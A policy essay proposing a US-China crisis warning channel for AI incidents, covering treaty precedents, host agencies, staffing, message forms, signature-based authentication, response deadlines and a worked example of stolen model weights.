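Governments wrote the nuclear accident convention after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries promptly about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could affect others. Each member must also have a contact point available at all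 hours. Yet no country gave notice of the release that caused a radioactive cloud in 2017. Scientists could still measure the cloud and estimate where it came from, but other countries would have nothing to measure after a theft of model weights.

### Why some channels lasted

The longer-lived channels differ from the others in that they have routine business, deal with a narrow subject, and can be used without a national leader's decision. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw similar lessons from the maritime consultations, crediting regular meetings, a narrow scope, and the practical or strategic value that both sides saw in taking part.

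These features probably matter, but the comparison can't prove it. The nuclear centres connected Washington with Moscow, so their success may have depended on the partner as much as on the design. The maritime consultations involved China, and still stopped for about two years when relations worsened.

China's behaviour supports the use of written notices. China has had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to give notice of ballistic missile launches, and it told the United States in advance about a test launch into the Pacific in September 2024. But Beijing rarely uses crisis links when crises erupt, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. One possible explanation is that Chinese officials find it easier to send a short technical notice than to take a call from an angry counterpart.

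Explanations of the missed calls are mostly guesses. One is that no official in Beijing dares to speak before the leadership has decided what happened. Another is that China sees a reliable hotline as an invitation for American ships and planes to take more risks near its coast. There is firmer evidence that China sometimes stays silent to show displeasure, because it openly used the 2022 cancellations as retaliation. The first guess is easy to act on by giving the duty officer standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived, without commenting on it.

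### The two IAPS proposals

Elmgren and Koh wrote the more detailed proposal for a warning channel as a preview of research at IAPS. They found that the existing lines fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience to political shocks. Their channel would follow seven principles:

- It has two members, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
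- It carries only technical information about incidents, and regular non-emergency exchanges keep it in working order.
- It is voluntary and for communication only, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage for either side.
- It deals with shared risks, such as malfunctions and theft by third parties, and leaves hostile acts by states to other channels.
- Both governments formally recognise it, fund it and provide for its renewal.
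- Civilian agencies run it, since military links may be the first to suffer in a political dispute.
- It can later take on more subjects or more countries.

They also propose three tiers that determine when the two sides use the channel and how it operates. They expect the American side to worry that China will demand something in return for joining, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, so that neither can use the channel as leverage in wider negotiations. Washington's reaction to Claude Mythos and Xi's repeated calls for emergency warning systems are, in their view, signs that both governments feel this risk.

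Elmgren's other proposal, written with Godek, is for a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for incident notifications
- consulting after an incident and reviewing it

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups. These would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and civilian matters. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. For military AI that operates in the physical world, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels.

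The two proposals complement each other, since one mainly describes the warning line and the other describes the meetings around it. But Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts, while the dialogue would include military subgroups. A dispute over Taiwan could shut down those subgroups first. The civilian warning line should therefore have its own agreement and budget, so that it keeps working if the larger dialogue stops.

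Other advice mostly concerns which part of the channel to build first. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He finds that the United States and China lack both criteria for a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. A habit of talking would not provide that understanding, because officials who speak every month may still not know what to do when a warning arrives.

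Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The channel would have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development. That makes it easier to accept, but neither side could force the other to use it.

### Choosing the hosts

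Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American side, with CAISI's support. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear centre, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats will probably deal with AI models that have advanced hacking abilities. A State Department official directs the nuclear centre, and a senior military officer is the deputy. In an AI centre, the deputy could come from CAISI, whose staff know the developers.

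On the Chinese side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The foreign ministry is the natural counterpart of the State Department but lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration has this expertise and is close to the political leadership, so it could pass a warning to specialists without sending it up the political chain first. It is both a Party organ and a state body, and they would have it take part only as the latter. They leave open the possibility of it leading.

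Asia Society lists nine Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, including the army and the ministries of state security, public security, industry and science. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American responsibilities are also split. Each government should therefore choose one body to host the channel. The host should be able to send and acknowledge messages without asking the other bodies, and should send them copies. CAISI's changes of leadership are a reason for the agreement to name posts instead of people, with a substitute for each post.

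Treasury and trade officials negotiated the channel, but they would be poorly placed to run it. If the trade truce collapsed, a warning line inside the trade talks might end too. These officials could maintain their leaders' political support for the channel while another office did the daily work.

### The people on call

The host needs staff at night because office hours in the two capitals never overlap. In winter, Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington. If both offices worked from nine to five on weekdays, a warning sent from Washington at 5 p.m. on a Friday would go unopened in Beijing for 51 hours, which is longer than the notice the defence line requires.

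Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. An employee on a 40-hour week is available for about 32 hours after holidays, illness and training, so each government needs six people per desk. The State Department could need fewer new staff if its existing nuclear watch also handled AI messages.

The duty officers do not have to be AI experts, but they must be able to reach one quickly. Six specialists could each be on call one week in six, with a second person as backup. The specialists need security clearance, a secure way to read messages at home, and written permission to answer factual questions about an incident. Specialists from both countries should meet before the channel opens, because they will probably ask clearer questions of people they have met.

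### Writing the message

The first message should be a one-page form with fixed fields, which saves time and makes it harder to forget something. The nuclear accident convention is a good starting point because its notifications cover the time, place, likely cause, expected development and protective measures. For the AI fields, Elmgren and Koh point to the OECD framework, the AI Incident Database and CSET's AI Harm Framework.

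An AI warning also needs fields of its own: the model's relevant abilities, whether the system is still running, whether anyone can stop it, and whether copies exist. The sender should mark each claim "confirmed", "probable" or "unconfirmed", so that the receiver can act on a confirmed fact without waiting for the rest.

Experts should translate the field names and standard answers in advance, so that only a few sentences of each message need fresh translation. American engineers, for example, use "closed model" for a model whose weights are not public. A translator in a hurry could render it as *guanbi de moxing*, a model that has been shut down, instead of *biyuan moxing*, and a Chinese official might then conclude that the danger was over. The sender should write in its own language and attach a translation, and the original should prevail if the two differ.

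### Proving who sent it

A false warning could cause the panic that the channel is supposed to prevent, so the receiver has to confirm where a message came from. Digital signatures do this in four steps:

1. Each host creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key never leaves a protected device.
2. The two hosts exchange public keys in person.
3. For each message, the sender's device combines the text with the secret key to calculate a signature.
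4. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature. Changing a single character makes the check fail.

Each message also carries a serial number and the time, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an old warning as a new one. A signature proves only that the message came from the host's device, which a thief or a dishonest official could have used. For urgent messages, a second officer should confirm by calling back on a phone number both sides already know. A voice alone should never count as proof, because AI can imitate voices.

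The channel needs two independent routes, such as a dedicated cable and a satellite link, because an AI agent attacking telecommunications networks could also cut off the warning about its attack. *Call me maybe* warns that existing hotlines might not survive the conflicts they were set up for, and lists hacking among the threats.

### Response times, rehearsals and reviews

Different messages need different deadlines. The table shows one way to set up three levels of use, with illustrative times.

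| Level | Example | First message | Acknowledgement | Answer from a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Monthly summary of near misses | On a fixed date | 1 working day | Next meeting |
| Serious | Stolen weights, not yet in use | Within 24 hours of the government learning of it | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Urgent | An agent disrupting hospitals in the other country | Within 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

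An acknowledgement means only that somebody has read the message, which keeps it from becoming a political act. It should be the agreement's only firm requirement. A promise to explain an incident within an hour would encourage guessing.

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) prefers the comparison with disease, and public health already has a system for incident warnings. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The organisation can also ask a country about an outbreak it has heard about from other sources, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. An AI channel could include the same right to ask. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a Chinese official might have wanted to ask about it before any American was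 ready to send a warning.

Rehearsals should begin with simple test messages. American and Soviet operators tested the original 1963 hotline every hour. For the AI channel, one unannounced test a week would be enough to start with. If the other side answers all 52 tests in a year on time, the true failure rate in similar conditions is probably below 5.6%, by the same 95% standard used for red-teaming. That estimate does not cover a crisis, when conditions are different. The missed calls to Beijing came when relations were at their worst, so tests should continue through every political dispute, and the sender should inquire immediately through the embassy if one is missed.

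The two teams could rehearse a full incident twice a year. Organisers should include a complication, such as an absent specialist, a wrong translation or a newspaper story that blames one of the governments.

The two hosts should meet within 30 days of each real use of the channel. They would compare when each message left and arrived, which facts turned out to be wrong, which words caused confusion and what the receiver did with the warning. They should correct the form at the same meeting. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would be a good place for these reviews, which should not assign blame.

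### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose criminals steal the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities from an American developer. The developer alerts the US government at 01:25 UTC on 2 March 2027. One copy is already on a rented server abroad, so the American host treats the matter as urgent and sends this message 45 minutes later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and level | US-2027-004. Urgent. This is not an exercise. |
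| Time sent | 2 March 2027, 02:10 UTC (1 March, 21:10 in Washington; 2 March, 10:10 in Beijing) |
| What happened | Unknown persons copied the weights of a closed (unpublished) AI model. Confirmed. |
| When | Between 26 and 28 February. Probable. |
| Who did it | Probably a criminal group. We do not attribute this to any state. |
| What the model can do | It can help a beginner complete a step in a cyberattack that normally needs a specialist. Confirmed. |
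| Present state | At least one copy is on a server in a third country. Other copies are possible. The developer cannot switch them off. |
| Who may be affected | Organisations in any country, especially those with out-of-date software. |
| What you can do | Ask hosting companies to look for files with the attached digital fingerprints. |
| What we ask | Acknowledge by 02:25 UTC. Tell us if you find a copy. |
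| Next update | 08:10 UTC, or sooner if the facts change. |
| Standing terms | This notice admits no fault and accuses no government. |

The Chinese duty officer replies at 02:21: "We have received US-2027-004 in full. A technical specialist is reading it and will contact you by 03:10 UTC." The reply contains no opinion on the theft, so the officer can send it without asking a minister.

| Hours after the warning | What happens |
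|---|---|
| 0:11 | China acknowledges the message. |
| 0:48 | The Chinese specialist asks whether the weights were encrypted, and whether the developer has already released a fix for any software flaws the model knows about. |
| 1:30 | The American specialist replies that the weights were not encrypted. The second answer is "unknown or withheld". |
| 4:00 | China reports that it has given the fingerprints to its largest cloud companies. |
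| 6:00 | The United States sends its update. The third country has seized the server, but logs show three earlier downloads. |
| 9:20 | China reports a matching file on a server that a foreign customer rented. The hosting company has disconnected it. |
| 12:00 | The United States corrects the date of the theft to 24 February and marks the old date as wrong. |
| 15:40 | A news site claims that China stole the weights. The American host confirms that its statement about the thieves has not changed. |
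| 24:00 | Both sides move the incident from urgent to serious, agree on daily updates and set a date for the review. |

The fingerprints are the most debatable part of this message. They would let hosting companies search for the stolen files without being given a usable model, but they would also help a Chinese intelligence agency identify the file and keep it. Washington would have less reason to withhold them once criminals had started sharing copies. If the only copy were still on one server, Washington would do better to have the third country seize that server before sending Beijing the fingerprints.

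A failed search would also prove little. Compressing the weights or altering one number in them changes the fingerprint, so competent thieves could disguise a copy in minutes. In the example, China found at most one of the three downloads. The warning mainly helps by giving banks and hospitals in both countries time to update their software and by telling China about the theft before it reads the accusation.

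### Silence and false messages

The sender should plan for no reply. If 15 minutes pass without an acknowledgement, the duty officer can try the second route, then the embassy, then the older hotline. Meanwhile, the sender should keep protecting its own systems and warning others. The agreement could also state that neither side will suspend the channel in protest. An angry leader could still suspend it, but doing so would look worse.

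Messages can also be false. The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American specialists and officials feared new crisis lines with China could be used for attack or deception. An attacker might, for instance, blame a deliberate cyberattack on a runaway AI agent, hoping the victim would delay its defence. It could also send many minor warnings to keep the other side's specialists busy during a real operation.

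Warnings should favour information that the receiver can use without believing the sender. If Beijing reports that an AI agent has escaped, it can include the internet addresses the agent is using, and American companies can block them whether or not the report is true. Neither government should lower its defences because of a message alone. To help settle later disputes, the sender could attach a digital fingerprint of its incident log, as with test logs, and show the log to an agreed expert at the review.

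### Intelligence and blame

Every warning shows the receiver what the sender can detect and how fast, and may show which company has weak security. Elmgren and Koh would keep both attribution and intelligence exchange out of the channel. The fixed form also helps limit what a warning reveals, if the sender fills in every field and writes "unknown or withheld" both when it lacks the information and when it is keeping it secret. If the sender left fields blank only to protect secrets, each blank would reveal that it was withholding something.

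The receiving host will still pass messages to its intelligence services, and the sender could not check a promise not to. The sender should therefore include only what it can safely reveal to those services. Routine exchanges need the same care, because a year of individually harmless summaries may reveal a pattern.

Fear of blame is another reason to stay silent. The standing terms in the example address the diplomatic side of that fear. Each government could also promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions or export restrictions, though it could still act on evidence from other sources. The nuclear accident convention lets a country supply information in confidence, and an AI agreement could likewise let a country keep a company's name confidential.

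### Leaving the companies out

The nuclear centres exchange messages about things governments themselves do, such as moving missiles, so the sender has the facts. But frontier AI belongs to private companies, which the United States regulates lightly. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore concludes that the nuclear model is pointless for AI unless states regulate the companies. She also worries that a dialogue between states would hide failures for which developers are responsible.

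"Pointless" seems too strong. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion publicly while OpenAI's role was still unknown, and Washington could have used a working channel to tell Beijing about the intrusion the same day. But Al-Sayed is right that the channel depends on what companies tell their governments. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing.

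Companies can take part without access to the channel itself. Each large developer and cloud company could give its own government's host a phone number that someone answers at any hour, and join the rehearsals twice a year. The American side reportedly meant to go further before the September talks by asking laboratories in both countries to share information on threats (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). To keep developers accountable, each government could publish a summary that names the company once the review is complete and the danger has passed.

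### Incidents that leave only minutes

Some AI incidents would happen too fast for a civilian office to handle. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from experts in an unofficial dialogue that helps inform the official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The experts' proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

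Al-Sayed describes how such an incident could escalate. Nuclear forces share some communications systems with conventional ones, so an agent that broke into an ordinary military network might also disrupt nuclear command. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. If an incident escalated this way, a 15-minute acknowledgement could come too late.

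The civilian duty officer therefore needs a direct connection to the military command centre and a rule for handing over an incident immediately. The two militaries would have to waive the defence line's 48-hour notice for such cases. The planned military memorandum on crisis communication is the obvious place to make that change. The militaries could also rehearse the handover with an invented incident before a real one occurs.
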